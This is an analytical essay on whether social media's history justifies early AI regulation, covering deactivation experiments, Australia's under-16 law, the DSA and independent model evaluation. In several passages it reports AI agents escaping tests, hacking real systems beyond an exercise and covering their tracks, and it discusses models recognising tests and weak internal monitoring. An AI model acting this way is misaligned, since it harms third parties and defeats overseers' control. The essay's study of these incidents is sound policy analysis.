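In 2017, Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, killing thousands of people and driving more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported the following year that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred. In November 2018, Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Social media can therefore contribute to sudden, irreversible harm, such as these deaths, as well as to slow harm.

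This harm still came about differently from a cyberattack by an AI agent. The army did the killing, and hateful posts contributed to hostility that had built up over years. Local groups had warned Facebook long before 2017, so the company had time to hire more moderators who could read Burmese, even though nobody could predict when the violence would come. Diffuse harm can contribute to a catastrophe, so watching for its early signs matters for AI as well.

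AI also causes gradual harm. Besides the possible link between companion apps and loneliness, the *International AI Safety Report* describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust a system's output without checking it. Leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, according to the report. If the systems shifted every user by 0.05 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, about 6.3 million more people would be above the threshold. Nobody has shown an effect of that size, but a regulator who looked only for catastrophes would miss it if it existed.

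### Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology"

Some skeptics think fear of catastrophe has distorted AI policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They think it may transform society, but people can stay in control of it without drastic new laws.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rests part of its case on speed. It distinguishes new AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products, and argues that methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around it. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because failures make organizations cautious.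 For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a fraudster. They would put the main defenses elsewhere, such as in email filters and checks on orders for biological materials. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to resist and recover from harm from any source. They reject "nonproliferation", or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and everyone would then depend on the same few models, whose flaws would affect them all.

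Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a speculative risk. They mean that further research could show the true risk to be zero, much as better measurements removed the fear that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, inequality, job losses and the erosion of trust deserve more attention than catastrophe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that resilience matters for diffuse risks too. If they are right, social media is a better precedent for AI than it would be if catastrophe were the main danger.

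The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted only the economic half of this argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he asked whether AI was normal at all. His answer, as Kapoor and Narayanan summarize it, was that models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers do not foresee, which can justify a government in stopping their sale. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens likewise thought Kapoor and Narayanan closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but objected that gradual effects do not show AI to be continuous with past technologies, since effects that are gradual at first may not remain so.

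Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They granted that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganize. Their case against restricting AI to prevent misuse depends on defenders being able to keep up. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions might delay attackers by those months, which they say governments should use to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They admit that governments have so far been poor at such work, which is a serious difficulty for a strategy that depends on it.

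The escapes of 2026 tested some of these claims. The original essay held that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not proved themselves in this way and had no customers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

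They maintain that another prediction held up, because the agents' misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, which left society time to react. They add that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. Cotra doubts that the world will get another warning this clear before it is too late. The incidents cannot settle that disagreement, because they show only that one kind of failure came to light early. Cyberattacks leave traces on computers and often fail harmlessly, so developers may get several warnings, but the first clear sign of failure with a biological weapon could be an outbreak.

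## What studies show about social media harm

The second premise of the "too late" argument is that social media did serious harm while governments waited. Researchers have run large experiments and followed thousands of children, and they still disagree about how much harm social media does and to whom. Campaigners nevertheless often treat the premise as settled.

### Paying adults to leave Facebook and Instagram

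The largest experiment took place before the 2020 US presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27 percent to stay off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Participants reported before and after how often they had recently felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

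Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook gain would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Therapy and other psychological treatments improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

The Instagram result is disputed and is best read as suggestive. Taken alone, it has a p-value of 0.016, meaning that if Instagram had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 16 of every 1,000 experiments. But the project measured 61 outcomes, nearly all of them political. With 61 tests and no real effects, about three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. Correcting for this raised the Instagram p-value to 0.139, above the threshold, while the Facebook p-value was still only 0.002. Someone who cared only about emotional state from the start would not be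 picking a lucky result out of many, and could reasonably use the uncorrected figure. The researchers published both.

Nicastro (2025), in *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, attacked people for sharing the results online as "shocking". The article quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who thinks that effects below 0.21 standard deviations can't be distinguished from noise and that people wouldn't notice effects below 0.41. A threshold of 0.21 seems too high for an experiment this large, in which chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than about 0.03. However, the participants knew they had quit, which could have biased their answers. Effects too small for people to notice can also add up across a large population.

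The experiment has other limits. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited finished it, and nobody under 18 took part. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the result compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube and is weak evidence about life offline. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, well over twice the average gain, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

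### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened to one college after another in 2004 and 2005, which gave economists a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' health. Suppose depression rises from 10 to 13 percent of students at a college that has just gained Facebook, and from 10 to 12 percent at one still waiting for it. Other events that year presumably affected both colleges, so the method attributes only the extra percentage point to Facebook. The estimate is wrong if depression rates at the two colleges were already following different trends.

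Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports that this meant a 9 percent increase in depression and a 12 percent increase in generalized anxiety disorder. Braghieri and colleagues think students' mental health worsened probably because they compared themselves unfavorably with others.

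The study's main weakness is that it examined an old version of the product. According to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, the early site had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. A modern feed might do more or less harm than that site, and we cannot determine which from the college data.

### Correlations among teenagers

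Most of the public argument is about teenagers, for whom the evidence is largely correlational. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain in thousands of defensible ways. Technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation. Eating potatoes had a negative association almost as strong.

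A 0.4 percent share of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, since 0.06 squared is roughly 0.004. A teenager one standard deviation above average in technology use would be about 0.06 standard deviations below average in well-being. The Facebook effect in the 2020 experiment was the same size. Skeptics can describe such an effect as less than half a percent of the variation, campaigners can multiply it by 100 million users, and both can accept the same estimate. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes the same dispute over an effect of 0.09.

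Critics including Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, objected that Orben and Przybylski had lumped social media together with other screens, and girls together with boys. Correlations also don't show whether the social media use or the unhappiness came first. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. The strength of a correlation is therefore poor evidence of the size of the true effect.

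An average can also hide the shape of a relationship. 1News' *Some social media use can benefit teen mental health* (2026) describes three years of data on more than 100,000 Australian children, in which moderate users generally fared better than both children who never used social media and those who used it most. A straight line drawn through this U-shaped pattern can look almost flat. The children who never used social media may also have differed in other ways, such as having fewer friends to talk to.

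A study that followed 1,200 Melbourne children for a decade linked social media use to small increases in mental health problems among both boys and girls, with the strongest effect in girls aged 12 and 13, according to EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents, landmark study reveals*. Cunningham (2026), in *Young teens risk mental health harm after one year of social media*, reports that girls of that age who used social media for at least two hours a day had about 11 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 a year later than girls who used it for less than an hour. Measuring symptoms a year after use helps to establish the order of events. But the study didn't assign the girls' hours of use, and trouble at home could lead a girl both to scroll more and to become depressed.

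### Feeds and political attitudes

The 2020 election project also tested the complaint that feeds polarize voters. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the researchers detected no significant change in polarization or political knowledge. Other teams in the project removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found little change in attitudes.

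The experiments lasted three months, a short time to change views people formed over decades. Everyone else, including journalists, politicians and the participants' friends, kept the ranked feed, so the experiments could not show what ranking does to a whole country. Critics added that Meta's emergency measures against false claims around the election may have made the ordinary feed tamer than usual.

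A later experiment on X did find an effect. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) left ranking on but changed how many posts hostile to the opposing party appeared in the feeds of about 1,250 users. Over ten days, this moved their feelings toward that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. What a feed promotes may matter more than whether software ranks it. Still, there is less evidence that feeds have divided whole electorates than that heavy use harms some young girls.

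### Haidt and Odgers

Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) did much to persuade governments to restrict teenagers' use of social media. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* explains that Haidt and the researcher Zachary Rausch ask whether ordinary use is safe for a young person and, as a separate question, whether smartphones and constant social media caused the rise in mental illness that began in the early 2010s.

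On safety, Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, find "overwhelming evidence" of severe and widespread harm. They draw on surveys of young people and the adults around them, correlational studies, experiments in reducing use, natural experiments and company documents. One well-known company study is Project Mercury, a deactivation experiment that Meta abandoned. Their case is stronger because such different sources agree. But the sources are not fully independent, since parents, teachers and teenagers have all heard the same warnings about phones.

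In a 2024 review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small, mixed or no associations. Where heavy use and depression go together, the reason may be that young people who are already struggling turn to social media more. Odgers accepts that platforms need reform, and in Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's social media ban for teens may not be the best solution* (2026) favors designing safer online spaces over bans.

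International comparisons give Odgers some support. *happiness and social media* (2026), a summary of the latest World Happiness Report, finds that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than 15 years ago. Elsewhere, social media is just as common, but young people's happiness has not fallen relative to that of adults. Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) adds that, across 47 countries, the gap in life satisfaction between students with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was six times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. Social media is therefore unlikely to explain the decline by itself, but it could still be unsafe for some children without the harm showing up in national trends.

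Experiments on individuals may also miss harm to groups. A girl who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who still make their plans there, so quitting might make her lonelier even if her whole class would be happier without it. Haidt puts great weight on this possibility. Allcott and colleagues accept that the effects could differ if many people left at once. Facebook reached whole campuses at once, and the college estimate of 0.085 is indeed larger than the 0.060 from paying individuals to leave. But the studies cover different products, ages and years, any of which could explain the gap.

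Some of the disagreement is about who should have to prove what. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Seven months earlier, the US Surgeon General had warned that there was too little evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. Both statements can be true. A parent who wants evidence of safety before letting a child use social media will find the Surgeon General's more relevant, while a judge asked to uphold a ban may want the proof of harm that the committee could not find.

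### Australia's age limit

Researchers could in principle use Australia's law to test the claim about groups, because it covers every child under 16 at once. Since December 10, 2025, the major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). Children and parents face no penalty. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026), in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, point out that even with perfect enforcement a 14-year-old could watch YouTube without logging in.

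In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, a BMJ study, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) questioned 408 adolescents just before the law began and again about three months later. More than 85 percent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over.

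To isolate the law's effect, the researchers compared teenagers just below 16 with those just above. The two groups should be nearly identical except that the law covers only one of them, so a sudden difference in use at the 16th birthday would probably be due to the law. They found no clear difference, but the comparison for daily use included only 87 people. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, and the margin of error ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a gap of 45 points, so they could easily have missed a useful reduction of 10 points.

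The regulator is running a larger evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered surveys before the law began and about three months afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
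| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Agreed that children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The evaluation has no comparison group of people the law doesn't cover, so other events may explain some of the changes it found. The regulator evaluating the law also helps enforce it, though outside academics reviewed the evaluation.

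Later results look similar. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a December paper in JAMA Pediatrics based on a July survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was close to that of a group surveyed in 2024. The sample is small, and the researchers compared two different sets of teenagers.

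Supporters of the law have more encouraging numbers. Haidt and two colleagues, whom Geraghty and Goldstein cite, note that platforms removed 4.7 million accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children. But a child can lose one account and keep another, so removals overstate the change in use. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia social media ban* (2026) describes a survey in which most parents and children reported benefits for children's mental health, even though half had kept at least some accounts. In the regulator's survey, only 11.5 percent of the children reported a positive effect of any kind, and 65.4 percent reported none. Both surveys relied on people's impressions of a much-publicized law, which are a poor substitute for measured changes in health.

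None of this reveals much about whether social media is harmful. Suppose that giving it up would improve a child's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for adults. Use fell by 4.4 percentage points in the regulator's survey, so the average child would gain:

0.044 × 0.06 ≈ 0.003 standard deviations

Researchers would need more than a million children in each of two groups to detect a difference that small. In a survey of 803, well-being would have looked unchanged whether or not social media was harming the participants.

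The early results also do not rule out that age limits can work. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30 to 50 percent after age checks began. BMJ Group reports that Amrit Kaur Purba wrote in an accompanying editorial that low compliance makes it hard to judge the Australian policy's potential. If platforms start checking ages properly and well-being still does not improve, that will be better evidence against the policy.

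### Slow evidence and the case for acting early

Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, but Braghieri and colleagues did not publish their study of it until 2022. Nineteen years after Facebook's launch, the National Academies still could not confirm that social media harmed the adolescent population as a whole. A government that waits for experts to agree about a new technology may wait more than fifteen years, and by then the evidence may be about a product that no longer exists.

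That is a reason to act on AI before there is a consensus. But the same research weakens the most popular argument for doing so, which is that inaction on social media led to a proven disaster. The research supports a more modest version of the second premise, in which adults are slightly happier without Facebook and heavy use probably harms some young adolescents, especially girls. That may be enough to justify simple precautions for children, such as silencing notifications at night, but it is weak support for burdensome restrictions on a different technology.

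Governments and companies could shorten the wait for evidence by planning measurements in advance. Australia's regulator surveyed 4,121 children before the age limit took effect and will follow them for two years. Facebook gave researchers a comparison group by accident when it opened to one college at a time. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world on a single day in November 2022, which left few people to compare its users with. A company could create a comparison group by launching a companion chatbot in some regions six months before others.

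## Who holds the evidence

Evidence about social media came slowly, partly because the companies held the records of what users did and decided which outsiders could study them. AI developers hold similar records, and they also have models that nobody outside the company has used.

### Access that platforms could withdraw

In the late 2010s, social media companies began to let outside researchers see some internal data. Belli, who worked at Twitter at the time, recalls that they had realized their products might seriously affect society. No American law required this openness, so they could end it whenever they liked:

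- **2021:** Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying how political advertisers target users. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw.
- **2023:** Twitter ended academics' free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.
- **2024:** Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed researchers and journalists which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

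Facebook said it had suspended the New York researchers to protect privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest. The general worry about privacy had some basis, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz.

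Even the large experiments around the 2020 election went ahead only because Meta agreed to them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this "independence by permission".

### Project Mercury and Frances Haugen

A company can also withhold its own findings. In 2020, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran Project Mercury, the abandoned experiment that Haidt and Rausch cite. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports allegations by lawyers for American school districts, who obtained internal documents. According to the lawyers, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped further work and internally dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that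 the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another likened keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its methods were flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on cherry-picked quotes. The objection to the methods has some merit, because people who know they have quit Facebook may expect to feel better. Allcott and colleagues' much larger experiment, run the same year with Meta's cooperation, has the same weakness, but researchers still learned something from it because they could read and debate its methods. Meta's documents on Project Mercury were not public when the allegations appeared.

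The best-known disclosures about Facebook came from Frances Haugen, a product manager there who copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021 and gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and The Wall Street Journal. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. On 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The slides support both descriptions, but surveys of this kind cannot establish cause.

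Vykhrest, who once worked on safety at TikTok, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) that companies should disclose failures before someone leaks them, because the failures will become public either way. That may be too optimistic. The findings of Meta's Project Mercury took five years to surface, and did so only because a lawsuit gave the plaintiffs access to the company's documents. Nobody knows how many other findings never surfaced. A leak also depends on one person's courage and on which documents that person chooses. American law protected Haugen mainly because she reported that a listed company had misled its investors, and it offered much less protection to an employee whose only complaint was harm to children.

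### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU responded by making disclosure a legal duty. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Each year:

1. The platform assesses the risks its service creates, including illegal material, threats to elections and harm to children or mental health. It must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
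2. It takes steps to reduce the risks, for example by changing its ranking software.
3. An independent auditor, whom the platform pays, checks whether it has complied with the law.
4. If the auditor is not fully satisfied, the platform has a month to set out what it will change or justify leaving things as they are.
5. The platform publishes the reports, from which it may remove confidential information.

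Researchers also gain the right to collect a platform's public data, such as posts and view counts. To obtain internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security before ordering the platform to provide it. A platform can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

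Platforms published the first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. These give outsiders something to criticize, but each company still describes its own risks. An auditor can confirm that a company followed the required steps without learning whether children are any better off. The European Commission has also had to enforce the right to public data. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. This was the first fine under the law.

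Researchers could not request internal data under the DSA until October 29, 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. By December 2026 they had had 13 months, which is little time to pass the checks, receive data and publish a study. The DSA shows that a legislature can take control of access away from companies, but it is too early to judge how much researchers will learn from it.

### Testing a model before its release

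Belli objects that AI companies, like the platforms before them, test themselves. They also choose the methods and define what counts as harmful, and the main laws on AI testing rely mostly on the companies' own reports. Under EU food law, by contrast, legislators define what "safe" means and national authorities take their own samples.

Chatbots are also harder to study in use. Researchers can record what a feed shows on public profiles, but only the user and the company can see a private chat. Outsiders have to ask people to donate their conversations, which is slow, and the people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

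In another respect, outsiders can learn more about a model than about a feed. What a feed shows depends on what millions of people have posted, so nobody can repeat a test under the same conditions. Testers can give a model the same task a hundred times, change one word and try again, all before the public has used it. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined abilities such as deception, planning laboratory work and carrying out cyberattacks.

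Repetition matters because models do not behave the same way each time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and ran it 43 times. In nine of those runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. A single run would have had a 79 percent chance of missing the problem. But even 43 clean runs would not have ruled it out, because a model that misbehaves 6.7 percent of the time would still get through all of them about once in 20 attempts:

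(1 − 0.067)^43 ≈ 0.05

For a failure that could kill many people, a rate far below 6.7 percent would still matter.

Testers also work under tight constraints. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had given Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, but had too few difficult tasks to establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

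METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It thought the model's ability to recognize tests could have made the test results less reliable, and it noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR still judged the risk of catastrophe very low, but its confidence rested partly on evidence available only after the release, since the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident.

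### Evaluators inside AI companies

Tests before release also miss models that a company uses but never sells. In July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. Outsiders need access to the company's internal work to assess such models.

Two companies began to provide it that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in mid-November.

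| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

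METR's best-known review of Anthropic took place under older and weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

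METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the same may not be true of its successor.

METR's deeper access led to a different problem in November. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

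*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what such access can reveal. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but left out how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but says the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

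Six weeks before those redactions, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, not just their verdicts. Cotra wrote that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify and that the science is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's judgment alone. Published evidence would also help readers tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR, so the November report shows how difficult it is to publish evidence, even for an organization that wants to. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

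Some critics think the arrangement does more harm than good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses the social ties and says it shares an office with some AI company employees.

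METR's record suggests that it provides at least some check on Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

Outside scrutiny can also make a company look harder at its own records. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 test records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was gathering material for METR when it discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Meta allegedly knew what Project Mercury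 had found and kept quiet, whereas Anthropic had not known about the evidence it held.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because more staff or a separate office would not fix the problem. Under the DSA, the platform pays its auditor, but the law requires the audit. METR tested Mythos 5.1 without pay, but any access that depends on Anthropic's goodwill can end, as Twitter's free data access did.

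Employees are another source of evidence. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company. SB 53 now forbids large developers from punishing employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. This is closer to the protection Haugen lacked, but it covers a narrow group of staff and offers little to an employee worried about lonely teenagers.

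### A legal right of access, with security limits

Outsiders lost the ability to see what was happening on social media because the companies held the evidence and could withdraw access at will. AI companies are in the same position, even with the voluntary promise of outside auditors in the White House Accord, so outsiders need a legal right of access here too. The most useful part of the DSA to copy is the rule that a regulator rules on a company's objections to disclosure. Under such a rule, a regulator could have read the passages that Anthropic removed in November and decided which removals protected the public and which mainly protected the company from competitors.

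Rules for access to models would have to be stricter than those for platform data, where the main danger is to users' privacy. Criminals or a hostile government could use a stolen model's most dangerous abilities, so evaluators should run models on the developer's computers and never receive a copy of the weights. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run publicly available models, and that in May others probed its systems for internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

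Unlike a dataset of old social media posts, a model under test can also do harm. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its test of Mythos 5, but no longer does so by default. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic now imposes security requirements on outside evaluators. A legal right of access should come with similar requirements, but a regulator should set them so that a company cannot use them to exclude its critics.

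These precautions limit how many people can examine the most dangerous models, and a small group of evaluators is more likely to grow close to the companies. Most research on chatbots does not need these precautions. To find out whether companion chatbots make people lonelier, researchers need conversations and surveys, not an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. The DSA's procedure for internal data would suit that work with few changes, as long as researchers protect users' privacy.

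## Acting before harm is proved

Research on Facebook shows that a government waiting for proof of harm may wait fifteen years, but one that acts at once may restrict something harmless or regulate the wrong part of a technology. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### Collingridge's dilemma

Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its social effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, many other things depend on the technology and, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow." *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts the example of the car. In 1908, lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble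 with leaded gasoline. Today the pollution is well known, but whole cities depend on cars.

People who say that governments regulated social media too late usually mention only the second half of the dilemma, that the platforms were entrenched by the time the EU adopted the DSA. They leave out how little anyone knew in 2004, when Facebook did not yet have a feed to regulate. The pattern may be repeating with AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

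*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: keep regulation flexible, or try to predict a technology's effects earlier. Collingridge had little faith in prediction and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and cheaply, and undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few large ones. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, so deliberate policy can ease it.

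Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can judge early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody expected. Following Collingridge's advice therefore requires some of the foresight he thought impossible. This objection is less damaging where the difference between two options is obvious. Nobody needs a forecast to see that keeping a model on the developer's own computers is easier to correct than publishing its weights.

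### A model of when to adopt

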